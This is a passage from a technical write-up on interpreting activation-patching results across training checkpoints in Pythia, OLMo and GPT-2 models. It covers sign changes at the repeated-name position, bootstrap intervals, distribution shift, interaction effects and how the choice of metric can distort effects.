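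They tested the choice of layers less extensively. In a separately trained 160M model, they divided the 12 layers into four bands and patched S2 in each band on 300 prompts. The effects were +0.447 in layers 0 to 2, +0.388 in layers 3 to 5, +0.443 in layers 6 to 8, and +0.133 in layers 9 to 11, and all four intervals were above zero. The band from the main experiment doesn't have the largest effect, so these results give no sign that they benefited from picking it. But they ran this test only at step 2,000, before that model's floor at step 2,850, so it doesn't show whether the negative effect at maturity depends on the layers.

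The nine additional 160M runs tested with the input edit come from PolyPythia, a collection of Pythia models trained with variations. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine, with floor accuracies from 14.7 to 36.3 percent, and the edit raised LD in every run, by 0.582 to 1.508.

These nine runs replicate only half of the reversal, because the paper reports the edit's effect only at the floor. They also test the input edit rather than the S2 patch, and the input edit's effect on LD mostly mirrors the native LD. So they are good evidence that the dip recurs across training runs, but weaker evidence about the causal role of the S2 activation. Related sign changes appear in other model families and on another task.

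### How closely to space the checkpoints

The released Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart around the dip, so a researcher who finds a positive effect at one checkpoint and a negative effect at the next knows only that the sign changed somewhere in between. If two components both change within the same gap, the researcher can't tell which changed first. Large changes can happen within a single gap. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that the share of heads attending mainly to the first token went from 7 to 70 percent between two consecutive checkpoints on the grid.

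The separately trained 160M model has a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip, so Dahiya and Blondin could place the lowest point of the dip at step 2,850. The official model has the same architecture, but its lowest measured accuracy is at step 2,000, so precise timings from one run don't necessarily apply to another.

Even with closely spaced checkpoints, the first one whose interval excludes zero isn't necessarily where the effect began. More prompts would narrow the intervals, so an earlier checkpoint could become the first to exclude zero even though the model is the same. Searching dozens of checkpoints for a sign change also makes a false positive more likely, so it's better to decide in advance which two to compare, such as the floor and the mature one. To show a sign change, both intervals need to exclude zero, on opposite sides. A reliable difference between the two effects isn't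 enough, since an effect that falls from +0.9 to +0.3 has changed without changing sign.

### Intervals from a few templates

The intervals for the copying heads come from *bootstrapping*. The researcher draws a new sample from the existing prompts, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the sample's mean effect, repeat both steps thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the means.

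Dahiya and Blondin use two versions of the bootstrap. The *item-clustered* bootstrap draws items, keeping together the paired prompts that belong to each item. The *template-to-item nested* bootstrap first draws sentence templates, then draws items within each one. The second is stricter because prompts from the same template share most of their words, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated sentences. Another reason to treat templates separately is that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Adding more names to the same few templates is therefore no substitute for testing more templates.

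For the replacement of the copying heads at the floor, the two versions give these intervals:

| Model | ΔLD | Item-clustered | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained 160M | +0.180 | [0.110, 0.248] | [0.004, 0.362] |
| Official 160M | +0.804 | [0.657, 0.958] | [0.529, 1.132] |
| Official 410M | +0.285 | [0.210, 0.362] | [0.179, 0.388] |
| Official 1B | +0.381 | [0.315, 0.450] | [0.165, 0.640] |

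Every interval is above zero, but the nested interval for the separately trained model is only barely so. On the three-name margin, the nested intervals for that model and for 1B include zero, while the item-clustered intervals don't.

Even the nested intervals are fragile, because this experiment has only three templates for the official models and four for the separately trained one. With three templates, a resample has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7 percent) of drawing any given template all three times. That is more than the 2.5 percent that the interval leaves out at each end, so its lower limit is roughly the result from the worst template alone.

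Suppose three templates have effects of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, each measured with negligible error. The nested bootstrap gives an interval of 0.5 to 1.1. A standard t-interval runs from about 0.05 to 1.55. It assumes that template effects are normally distributed, and it is wider because it accounts for the difficulty of estimating the variation between templates from only three values. A fourth template with an effect near zero would not be very surprising, but the bootstrap interval makes it look very unlikely.

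Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge that they used few templates and report both bootstraps for that reason. Ten templates with 30 prompts each, as in their test of the layer bands, are a better use of 300 prompts than three templates with 100 each. Neither bootstrap measures the variation between training runs, because every resample comes from the same trained model.

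## How distribution shift can produce or distort a sign change

More templates and more training runs make a measured effect more precise, but they don't correct a patch that puts the model in a state it would never reach on ordinary text. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or activations in an intervention and those the model normally meets in that place. It can affect a comparison across checkpoints in three ways:

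- The control prompts may differ from the test prompts in more than the feature the researcher wants to study.
- The replacement activation may be unlike anything the later layers receive in that context, even when it comes from an ordinary sentence.
- The source and target activations may move apart as the model trains, so the same two prompts produce a bigger change at some checkpoints than at others.

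A distortion that stays the same throughout training can still create a sign change. If it lowers every ΔLD by 0.4, a true effect that falls from +0.9 to +0.3 will appear to fall from +0.5 to −0.1.

### Control prompts unlike the test prompts

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small does the naming task by finding the repeated name and suppressing it. That procedure should fail when both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* with prompts that insert "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that her name repeats too, and with a longer version that mentions her three times. They measured LD for the whole model and for the circuit alone, replacing everything outside it with average values.

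| Mentions of Mary | LD, whole model | LD, circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| One (the usual task) | 3.484 | 3.119 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 |

The circuit did better than the whole model on prompts where it should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the averaging. In the circuit, only information from S2 reaches END through the duplicate-token heads, so the averaging removed the same information about every other name. The later heads therefore always suppressed the name at S2, which is always the wrong answer. In the whole model, one of these later heads, L8H6, divides its attention between S2 and the second mention of Mary.

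This artefact is invisible on the usual prompts because John is the only repeated name. A sign change measured with one prompt format could also contain an artefact that only another format would reveal. The 34 hand-written sentences that Dahiya and Blondin used vary the syntax, but each still repeats only one of its two names. Prompts that repeat both names would be a harder test of the reversal at S2.

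### A replacement that does not fit its surroundings

A patch can produce an unnatural activation even when every value in it comes from a natural one. In a geometric example from Grant and colleagues, the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on its edge, but a patch that takes the first coordinate from the first point and the second coordinate from the second produces (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r* from the centre and outside the disc. The S2 patch replaces a whole vector, so it doesn't mix coordinates like this, but it does combine a vector from one run with activations from another.

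The unnatural part *v* of an activation does not affect the next layer's output if that layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W* and *Wv* = 0. Grant and colleagues call such differences from natural activations harmless for most claims about what the later layers do.

Other differences activate what they call *hidden pathways*, parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs. They built a small network with three hidden units, in which a positive total means class A. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural class B inputs activate none. They then added the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs. The network classified both as A, but one of them only because of the third unit, which no natural input activates. The patch's expected effect on that input is therefore little evidence of how the network normally works.

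Distribution shift can also affect patches that replace only one direction within an activation. Grant and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which such a patch connected a part of the activation that later layers ignore to a *dormant* part. The dormant part never varies between natural inputs, but would change the output if it did.

An unnatural activation may also have no effect in one context and a large effect in another. In an extended version of the same network, no natural input produces class C when a certain context value is below 1. After the patch, a context value just above 0.75 is enough to produce it.

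This problem is worse when comparing checkpoints, because the later layers have different weights at each one. An unnatural replacement might fall in directions that have no effect on those layers at step 2,000 but activate a hidden pathway at step 143,000. ΔLD could then change sign even though the model never uses that pathway on ordinary text. Grant and colleagues designed their small networks to show that such failures are possible, so we can't infer from these examples how common the failures are in language models. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural distribution and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

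### The interaction effect

Even a natural replacement can have an effect that depends on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues separate out this dependence by comparing four runs. Let *a* be the clean prompt, *a′* the control prompt and M the component, and let Y(*a*, M(*a′*)) be the LD when the model runs on *a* but M has its activation from *a′*. Then:

- noising effect = Y(*a*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a*, M(*a′*))
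- pure effect = Y(*a′*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a′*, M(*a′*))
- noising effect = pure effect + INT

The pure effect is what denoising measures. The *interaction effect*, INT, is the difference between the two:

INT = Y(*a*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a′*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a*, M(*a′*)) + Y(*a′*, M(*a′*)).

In these formulas, a positive effect means that the clean activation helps, so the noising effect has the opposite sign to ΔLD. Here is a hypothetical case:

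| | M from the clean prompt | M from the control prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the clean prompt | 2 | 3 |
| Rest of the model on the control prompt | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, the clean activation lowers LD from 3 to 2, so the noising effect is −1. In the bottom row, the same activation raises LD from 0 to 1, so the pure effect is +1. INT is 2 − 1 − 3 + 0 = −2. The component hurts when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt and helps when it is processing the control. (Patched minus unpatched is +1 for both patches, which is why a ΔLD is hard to interpret unless the researcher also states the direction of the patch.)

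This happens in GPT-2 small, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three new names in the control. L9H6, one of the three name movers that copy the right answer, had a pure effect of +1.085 and a noising effect of −0.473. A researcher who used only noising would have counted it as harmful. The S-inhibition head L8H6 had a pure effect of −0.021 and a noising effect of +1.214. A researcher who noised one checkpoint and denoised another could therefore find a sign change in a head that had not changed.

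The sign can also depend on which other heads are working. The negative name mover L10H7 normally lowers LD, but after Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the three name movers, its noising effect became positive (+0.27). If the name movers don't yet work at an early checkpoint, a head like this might seem to change its role later, even though only the other heads have changed.

The noising effect is the right measure of what an activation does on the clean prompt, and INT is part of what it does there. The pure effect is not more correct, despite its name, and it can miss contributions too. It was close to zero for most of the duplicate-token and induction heads, because their signal has little use when the rest of the model is processing a sentence with no repeated name.

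### Distance and curvature

INT can only be large if both the component and its surroundings change a lot between the two prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts. δ_B is the change in its *bypass*, which is everything that carries information from the prompt to the later layers without passing through the component. C is the greatest curvature of the later computation across the four runs, which measures how far that computation is from linear. INT is zero if either change is zero or if the effects of the component and the bypass are additive.

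This bound helps explain why the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.919 with swapped names but only 0.509 with three new names. The correlation was 0.996 in a task where the control only changes one word from singular to plural. A close control keeps INT small, but it can also hide heads that matter. With swapped names, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, whereas with new names one of them, L5H5, came second.

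INT is probably a smaller problem for the S2 patch than for a patch of a single head. The target and the non-duplicate control are identical before S2, so the only bypass is whatever information attention has moved from S2 to later words in the layers before the patch takes effect. If it has moved none, δ_B is zero, and noising and denoising must give the same effect. A single head has a much wider bypass, which includes every other head in its layer. But Dahiya and Blondin only noised S2, so the size of INT there is unknown.

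### When the gap grows during training

The activations for two fixed prompts can move further apart during training. Early on, the model may represent "John, mentioned again" and "Alice, mentioned once" in nearly the same way, and later separate them clearly. The patch then changes the activations more at the later checkpoint.

A larger gap can reverse the sign even if the later layers respond to activations exactly as before. Let *m* and *b* be the distances of the component and the bypass from their respective values on the control prompt, and suppose LD = −*m* + 0.4*mb* at both checkpoints. Noising sets *m* to zero.

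| Checkpoint | *m* and *b* | Native LD | Patched LD | ΔLD | Pure effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | **+0.6** | −1 |
| Late | 4 | +2.4 | 0 | **−2.4** | −4 |

The pure effect is negative both times, but INT grows from 0.4 to 6.4 and outweighs it. The sign change in ΔLD is real, because the late model gives a better answer with its original activation than with the replacement. But it would be wrong to conclude that the later layers had learned to use the activation in a new way.

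### Random noise at S2

Dahiya and Blondin repeated the S2 patch with random vectors of the same length as the activations they replaced. They then made the same random replacement at three other positions in Pythia 160M. For comparison, the first row shows the matched patch from the non-duplicate control.

| Position | Replacement | ΔLD at the floor | ΔLD at maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Matched | +0.953 | −4.123 |
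| S2 | Random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| S1 | Random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| IO | Random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after S1 | Random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

At S2, the random and matched replacements had almost the same effect at both checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the reversal comes from disrupting the S2 activation and not from inserting another name. That seems right, since a random vector contains no name.

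The agreement also weakens the more interesting interpretation that the model's preference depends on the repetition at S2. The matched control is supposed to remove the repetition and leave most of the rest of the activation alone, while noise destroys all of it. If both have the same effect, the experiment shows only that the preference depends on something at S2.

The result makes a growing gap a less likely explanation. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector with the same length *n* as the original activation is almost at right angles to it, so the two are about 1.41*n* apart at every checkpoint. The random patch therefore makes the same-sized change relative to the activation's length early and late in training, and its effect still changes sign. However, the bypass could still have moved further from its value on the control prompt.

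LD can also hide side effects of the noise. If a random vector at S2 made the model less likely to name anyone, both names' logits could fall by the same amount and leave LD unchanged. Two patches with equal effects on LD may leave the model in quite different states, so the separate logits and the total probability of the two names are worth comparing.

### Trying to remove only the repetition

A narrower intervention would remove the information about repetition and leave the rest of the S2 activation in place. *Detection Without Suppression* reports that, during the dip, a linear classifier could tell with 99 percent accuracy from the S2 activation whether the name had occurred before. But a classifier reached about 89 percent in an untrained model, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information.

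Dahiya and Blondin found the direction that best separated repeated from non-repeated names at the 160M floor and subtracted increasing multiples of it from the S2 activation. Replacing the whole activation had raised LD, but subtracting this direction lowered it from −0.753 to −0.807 with the smallest subtraction and −1.072 with the largest. Subtracting random directions of the same size changed LD little. The largest subtractions may have pushed the activation outside its natural range, but even the smallest lowered LD. This repetition signal therefore doesn't seem to be what makes the S2 activation harmful at the floor.

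### What the other positions show

S2 is the only one of the four positions where the effect changes sign, but the early benefit and the later damage each occur at another position too. At the floor, noise at S1 helps more than twice as much as noise at S2. In the mature model, noise at the token after S1 does slightly more damage than noise at S2.

The early half is somewhat more specific to position. At the floor, the unpatched model gives the wrong name the higher logit, so noise that merely pulled the two logits together would have raised LD at any position. But noise at IO and at the token after S1 lowered LD further, and noise raised it only at the two positions that hold the repeated name.

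Dahiya and Blondin chose the token after S1 as a structural control, but it may not be a neutral position. Nainani and colleagues describe how, in GPT-2 small, previous-token heads copy information about S1 to the next token, where induction heads at S2 then read it. If Pythia does something similar, noise at that token would block one route the model uses to detect the repeated name. The effect of −4.450 could then come from losing that route or from general damage caused by the noise, and this experiment can't distinguish the two. A word with no known role in the circuit, such as "the" in "the store", would be a better control.

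### A control that cannot fail

Matched patching can't provide this kind of position control before S2. The target and the non-duplicate control have identical activations there, so the effect must be zero in every model, including an untrained one.

*Detection Without Suppression* reports an effect of 0.000 at an unnamed position other than S2. If that position came before S2, the result is therefore not evidence that the sign change is specific to S2. If it came after S2, the result is informative, but an effect of zero to three decimal places would be surprising because the activations there can differ between the two prompts. In the later experiment with random noise, noise at IO, which comes before S2, lowered the mature model's LD by 9.063, so a position before S2 can matter a great deal.

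A useful negative control must be able to give a nonzero result. To keep using matched replacements, the researcher could change an irrelevant earlier word, such as "store" to "park", and patch the activation at that word. A small effect would then be informative because the two activations would differ.

### Checks to run at each checkpoint

The simplest check is to measure how far each patch moves the activation, as a share of its original length. The researcher can compare this with the usual distance between natural activations at the same position on different prompts. If the patch is much larger than that, or if its relative size grows sharply between checkpoints, the researcher needs more evidence for the sign change. Measuring the change in the bypass as well shows whether INT could grow.

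*Partial patches* show whether the result depends on moving a long way. Instead of overwriting the original activation, the researcher uses a mixture:

(1 − *t*) × original + *t* × replacement,

and raises *t* from 0 to 1. If ΔLD is positive for small values of *t* and negative for the full patch, the sign depends on how far the patch goes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied such mixtures to six heads in GPT-2 small and found that INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. A straight line doesn't rule out INT, however. In the example with LD = −*m* + 0.4*mb*, LD changes in a straight line as *m* shrinks, even though INT is large.

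Detecting INT requires patching in both directions. This adds little work because the researcher already runs the control prompt to get the replacement activation. Scoring that run and adding one denoising run gives all four values in the formula. If noising and denoising both show the clean activation harming performance early in training and helping late, the reversal doesn't depend on which prompt the rest of the model was processing. If only noising shows the reversal, INT is responsible for the difference. This check doesn't work with random replacement, because no prompt produces the random vector and so there is no natural run to denoise.

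A sign change that appears with the non-duplicate control, another new name and random noise is unlikely to come from a quirk of one replacement, although all three could still destroy too much information. The average effect can also hide differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the GPT-2 small circuit, the pure effect's standard deviation across prompts was larger than its mean. Reporting the share of prompts with each sign would show whether the sign changed on most prompts or on just enough to flip the average.

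The most direct test of whether repetition matters is to make the same name swap in a sentence where no name repeats. The original patch replaces John's activation at S2 with Alice's when John is also at S1. For comparison, the researcher puts Bob at S1: "When Mary and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researcher then makes the same replacement at S2 and still scores Mary against John. The difference between the two effects measures how much the S2 activation's influence depends on John having appeared earlier.

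Dahiya and Blondin made a similar comparison by changing the words themselves. They measured a name's logit when the name appeared at both S1 and S2, at each one alone, and at neither, then combined the four values as in INT. The result was −1.052 at the Pythia 160M floor (95% interval −1.122 to −0.986) and was also negative at the other three floors they tested. Two mentions of John raised his logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. This counts against the idea that the early model gives repeated names an extra boost, and suggests that an early gain from patching S2 comes from removing a mention of John. The same comparison at the mature checkpoint would show whether repetition matters more there.

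## Separating the component's effect from the model's changed answer

The simplest explanation of the sign change at S2 is that the model changed its answer. Suppose a patch removes whatever makes the model prefer one name to the other. LD after the patch is then about zero, so

ΔLD ≈ 0 − LD(native) = −LD(native).

This effect is positive while the unpatched model prefers the wrong name and negative once it prefers the right one. A researcher could predict the sign change from the native LD without patching anything.

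In an extreme case, the researcher replaces the whole residual stream at END after the last layer with one fixed vector. The logits are then the same on every prompt, so LD averages zero over prompts that balance the two names. ΔLD therefore changes sign exactly when the model's preference does, regardless of what the model has learned.

### How well this fits the S2 patch

The share of the preference that a patch removes is −ΔLD divided by the native LD. A share above 100 percent means the patched model prefers the other answer.

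| Pythia 160M | Native LD | ΔLD if the patch erases the preference | Measured ΔLD | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | −0.753 | +0.753 | +0.953 | 127% |
| Mature | +3.790 | −3.790 | −4.123 | 109% |

Erasure predicts both signs and comes close to both sizes.

The balanced prompts make this outcome likely, for the same reason as with the input edit. Each target has a partner that differs only at S2, so if the patch overwrites everything that later words receive from S2, the model does the same computation on both and their LDs cancel.

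Random noise at S2 should have the same result on average, so with the balanced design, almost any S2 activation would produce the close agreement between the matched and random replacements.

The S2 patch therefore adds less to the native curve than it first seems. With balanced prompts, an average preference can only come from the word at S2. The patch shows that most of the information behind this preference was still at S2 in layers 3 to 5 and hadn't already reached later words in the layers below. It doesn't show that the early activation contained something specifically misleading.

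The mean LD can also be zero when the patched model scores one name higher than the other on every prompt. If it always scored the first name in the sentence 2 units higher, LD would be +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half.

In other models, the share removed changes more during training. These are the shares for the three other models where Dahiya and Blondin give both the native LD and the effect at an early and a mature checkpoint:

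| Model | Activation replaced | Share removed early | Share removed at maturity | Patched LD at maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Residual stream at S2 | 20% | 116% | −0.71 |
| GPT-2, first run | First feed-forward block | 76% | 120% | −0.67 |
| GPT-2, second run | First feed-forward block | 85% | 126% | −0.96 |

In OLMo, the early patch leaves about four-fifths of the wrong preference in place, so "erasure" describes it poorly. At maturity, the patch overshoots in all three models and in Pythia 160M, leaving each with a preference for the repeated name. Erasure alone doesn't explain why they all prefer that name. The patch may remove a signal to suppress the repeated name while other parts of the model continue to copy it.

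### Effects that do not follow the answer

Noise at S1 raised LD at both checkpoints. If patching simply erased the model's preference at any position, the effect of this noise would also have changed sign. At maturity, the noise raised LD from 3.790 to 5.869, although the unpatched model already preferred the right name. The sign of ΔLD therefore isn't always determined by the unpatched model's preference.

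This doesn't rule out erasure at S2. Noise at S1 leaves the target and its partner with different names at S2, so there is no reason to expect their LDs to cancel.

Two small models that Dahiya and Blondin trained on ordinary web text provide a test at S2 itself. In one of them, a matched S2 patch raised LD at 64 of 65 checkpoints, and the native LD was +0.141 at the end of training. Unless the native LD was positive at only one checkpoint, the patch sometimes raised an LD that was already positive, which erasure can't do. But this model's accuracy stayed close to chance, so this is weak evidence about a model with a strong preference.

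In another test, the Greater-Than task, the model should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a later year. The score is the total probability of two-digit endings above 23 minus the total probability of 23 and below. Accuracy is the share of prompts with a positive score. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activation at "23" with one from a prompt with a different starting year. In Pythia 410M, this raised the mean score by 0.097 at step 1,000 and lowered it by 0.667 at maturity. Accuracy at step 1,000 was already 55.3 percent.

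A patch can help on average before the model improves, even when accuracy is above one half. But the paper gives only the accuracy for this model and step, so it's unclear whether the mean score was also positive. If the model was wrong by larger margins than it was right, the mean could be negative, and moving it toward zero would count as an improvement. The patch also supplies another year, so there is less reason to expect a patched score of zero.

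### Normalised scores near zero

The share removed is a normalised score that is positive at both checkpoints, so it hides the reversal at S2. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted LDs, as Zhang and Nanda do, can instead create a reversal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, limits the usual reading of this ratio to cases where the gap is "positive and not too small".

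Suppose the corrupted LD is 0 at every checkpoint, so the gap equals the clean LD, and restoring one activation always raises the corrupted LD to 0.3:

| Clean LD | Raw effect | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | +0.3 | −0.40 |
| −0.10 | +0.3 | −3.00 |
| +0.10 | +0.3 | +3.00 |
| +3.80 | +0.3 | +0.08 |

The raw effect never changes, but the normalised effect goes from negative to positive and is largest in magnitude on either side of the crossing. Near the crossing, it is also very sensitive to measurement error. If the true gap is 0.10 but the researcher measures 0.05, the normalised effect doubles from 3 to 6.

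Zhao interprets values below 0 or above 1 as a sign that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. That may be right when the gap is large, but the values of −3 and +3 in this example come entirely from the small denominator.

### Probability and KL divergence

Scoring by the probability of the right name can also create a reversal, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. At the Pythia 160M floor, the right name has an average probability of 0.0118, so a patch can lower it by at most 1.2 percentage points but can raise it by far more.

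Suppose a patch raises the right name's logit by 1 on half of the prompts, lowers it by 1 on the other half, and leaves all other logits unchanged, so its average effect on the logit is zero. If the name starts at a probability of 0.0118 on every prompt, the average probability rises by 0.6 percentage points. If it starts at 0.9, the average falls by 3.6 points. Measured by probability, the patch would seem to help early in training and hurt later.

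The lower limit can also hide harmful components. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by replacing a name, they detected only one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small using probability, but both using logit difference.

They also tested *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's complete output distribution is from the clean run's. A restored activation scores well if it brings the output closer to the clean output. At the floor, the clean output favours the wrong name. An activation would therefore get a positive score early in training for restoring a preference for the wrong name, and later for restoring a preference for the right one. KL can show that an activation matters at both checkpoints without showing that its effect on the right answer reversed.

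### Larger logits

Growth in the overall scale of the logits can't reverse the sign of ΔLD. If training doubled every logit, the native LD, the patched LD and ΔLD would all double and keep their signs. Such growth does make effect sizes hard to compare. At S2, for example, the mature effect is 4.3 times as large as the early one, even though the patch removes a smaller share of the preference.

Larger logits can also push an effect past a fixed threshold. In an experiment with models trained on a symbolic task, Dahiya and Blondin counted a reversal when the effect was above +0.1 at one checkpoint and below −0.1 at the next. Under that rule, a change from +0.06 to −0.06 would not count as a reversal, but it would if all the logits were twice as large.

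The vocabulary ranks of the two names don't depend on the scale of the logits, and they also show the early preference. With rank 1 for the most likely token, the median ranks at the floor were:

| Model | Repeated name | Right name |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7 | 13 |
| Pythia 410M | 10 | 24.5 |
| Pythia 1B | 57 | 98 |

### Accuracy against mean LD

Mean LD depends on margins that accuracy doesn't measure. Two of the additional Pythia 160M training runs had the same floor accuracy, 30.7 percent, but their mean LDs were −0.688 and −1.074. In the mature 1B model, replacing the suppressing head reduced the mean LD from 3.226 to 1.634, but accuracy was still 99.3 percent, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the head had little effect.

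Mean LD and accuracy can also give opposite signs for a patch's effect at the same checkpoint. Suppose LD is +0.2 on 60 percent of prompts and −0.5 on the other 40 percent. Accuracy is 60 percent, but mean LD is −0.08. If a patch moves every LD close to zero and leaves half of them slightly positive, mean LD rises by about 0.08 while accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. A researcher who used mean LD at an early checkpoint and accuracy at a later one could therefore find a sign reversal even if the model had not changed.

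### When neither name is likely

At the Pythia 160M floor, the two names had an average combined probability of less than 4 percent, and *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely next token, almost never produced either. The model was therefore not usually answering "John" when it should have said "Mary", even though it gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

The patch at S2 probably made little difference to the model's greedy output. It raised the mean LD to +0.200, which would make the right name about 1.2 times as probable as the repeated one on a typical prompt. If the two names' total probability stayed the same, the right name would rise from about 1.2 to 2.0 percent and the repeated name would fall from 2.4 to 1.6 percent. The right name would then be the more probable of the two, but greedy decoding would still almost never produce either.

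The preference is still meaningful, because the model has to learn to rank the names correctly, and LD can show progress before the names become likely. But the positive ΔLD at the floor is evidence about a choice between two candidates, and calling it a repair of the model's answer would overstate the result.

### Ghost heads

Greedy scores, which are based on the answer from greedy decoding, can have the opposite problem and show a large effect when the output probabilities barely change. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) reports such cases in OLMo-3-7B on arithmetic and two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH500. The study applied activation patching throughout pretraining, mid-training and RL-Zero, a reinforcement learning stage, and compared greedy scores with a distributional measure based on the model's output probabilities.

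The two measures agreed on most components but disagreed at some attention heads. Patching these *ghost heads* often recovered the greedy answer but had almost no effect on the distribution. A near tie between the top two tokens could produce this pattern. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.31 and the right one 0.30, moving one percentage point from the wrong token to the right one changes the greedy answer but barely changes the distribution.

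The two measures disagreed most when the training objective shifted, and the disagreement declined within each phase. By mid-training, the patching effects had concentrated on a few heads where both measures agreed. RL-Zero didn't bring the ghost heads back, which is an exception to the pattern if we count reinforcement learning as a new objective. The study found ghost heads in three model families.

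A ghost head seems to have an effect under one measure but not under another, which is different from a sign change. Ghost heads matter here because the amount of disagreement between the measures changed during training. Under a greedy measure alone, a head could seem to become important at the start of a phase and unimportant later, while its effect on the output probabilities stayed close to zero. At the Pythia 160M floor, a greedy measure would probably miss the effect of the S2 patch altogether.

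### What to report at each checkpoint

The native LD, the patched LD and their difference should appear together at every checkpoint. Two models can have the same ΔLD for different reasons, as in this hypothetical case:

| Model | Checkpoint | Native LD | Patched LD | ΔLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| A | Late | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | Early | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| B | Late | +2 | +1 | −1 |

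In model A, the answer changed and the patch erased the preference both times. In model B, the unpatched preference stayed the same, so the sign change can't come from a changed answer. A plot of ΔLD alone would look the same for both models.

The S2 result is much closer to model A. Between the floor and maturity, ΔLD fell by 5.076. The native LD rose by 4.543 and the patched LD fell by 0.533, so about nine-tenths of the change comes from the model's changed answer. The same calculation would be useful for the 34 hand-written sentences, but Dahiya and Blondin report only accuracies and effects for them.

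The native LD has to come from the same prompts as the patched LD, because subtracting another experiment's native LD could change the sign of a small effect. At the 410M floor, the native LD was −0.702 in one experiment and −0.616 in another, and at the 1B floor it was −0.543 and −0.651.

Plotting each prompt's patched LD against its native LD shows patterns that are lost in the averages. If the patch erases the preference on every prompt, the points lie along a horizontal line at zero. If it adds the same amount to every LD, they lie along a line parallel to the diagonal.

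## Finding which computation was harmful early in training

The sign change at S2 shows where the model carries information that hurts its performance early in training and helps later. It doesn't identify that information, because the patch replaces the whole vector at S2. That vector may hold the name John, its place in the sentence, information that earlier heads brought from other words, and a signal that John has appeared before. Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge this limit and base their claim about the mechanism on separate experiments with individual attention heads.

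An activation's position can be a misleading guide to the information it carries. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) patched an image model that counts objects. They took one object's middle-layer activation from a picture of two objects and put it in the same place in a picture that contained only that object. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2 even though the object was the same in both pictures, so the activation must have carried information about the rest of the two-object picture.

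### The first account

The workshop paper *Detection Without Suppression* attributes the dip to a stage when the model detects that John repeats but can't yet use that to lower his score. During the dip, the paper's *linear probe* (the simple classifier that detects a repeated name from the S2 activation) was 99 percent accurate, but the S-inhibition heads did not yet have large effects. Those heads eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to LD as the name movers.

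A lack of suppression can't explain the dip by itself. A model with no preference between the two names would be right about half the time, but Pythia 160M was right on only 31.7 percent of prompts, so something must actively favour the repeated name.

The 99 percent accuracy is also less impressive given that a probe reached about 89 percent in the untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that random guessing is the wrong baseline for a probe because it doesn't separate what the model computes from what is already in the input. The paper compares each trained model with 100 randomised copies and measures the gain over them. Compared with the untrained model, training added about 10 percentage points at S2, rather than the 49 points measured against random guessing. The gain may still be real, since the error rate fell from about 11 percent to 1 percent, but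 a single untrained model doesn't show how much the baseline varies.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives one reason why an untrained model can score so well. On three tasks with numbers, probes on untrained models reached 86 to 89 percent. The test pairs were new, but each number in them had appeared in the probe's training data, so the probe could learn a value for each number without any comparison of the two. A probe at S2 could use a similar shortcut if some names were repeated more often than others in its training prompts. Using every name equally often in both roles, repeated and unrepeated, would prevent this.

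The later paper keeps missing suppression as part of the explanation but adds that some heads actively copy the repeated name to END. The timing is plausible. Tigges and colleagues cite earlier findings that induction heads, which also copy tokens, emerge after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of all sizes. The official models reach their floors within that range, at about 2.1 billion tokens for 1B and 4.2 billion for 160M and 410M. This doesn't show that the same heads are involved, so the case for copying depends on the interventions.

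### Selecting the heads

Dahiya and Blondin looked for harmful heads at each model's floor and kept the prompts for each stage separate:

1. Replace the output of one head at a time on a selection set of prompts. Keep the head if this raises both the right name's probability and the three-name margin, which is the right name's lead over the stronger of the repeated name and an unrelated third name.
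2. Rank the remaining heads by their replacement effects on a second set of prompts.
3. Freeze the set of heads, so that no later result can change it.
4. Build control means for the frozen heads, replace all the heads' outputs with them at once, and score the result on prompts with other names and templates.

The first stage uses only the sign of each effect, so there is no threshold to adjust. Leaving out how strongly a head writes toward either name also avoids assuming in advance that harmful heads are copying heads.

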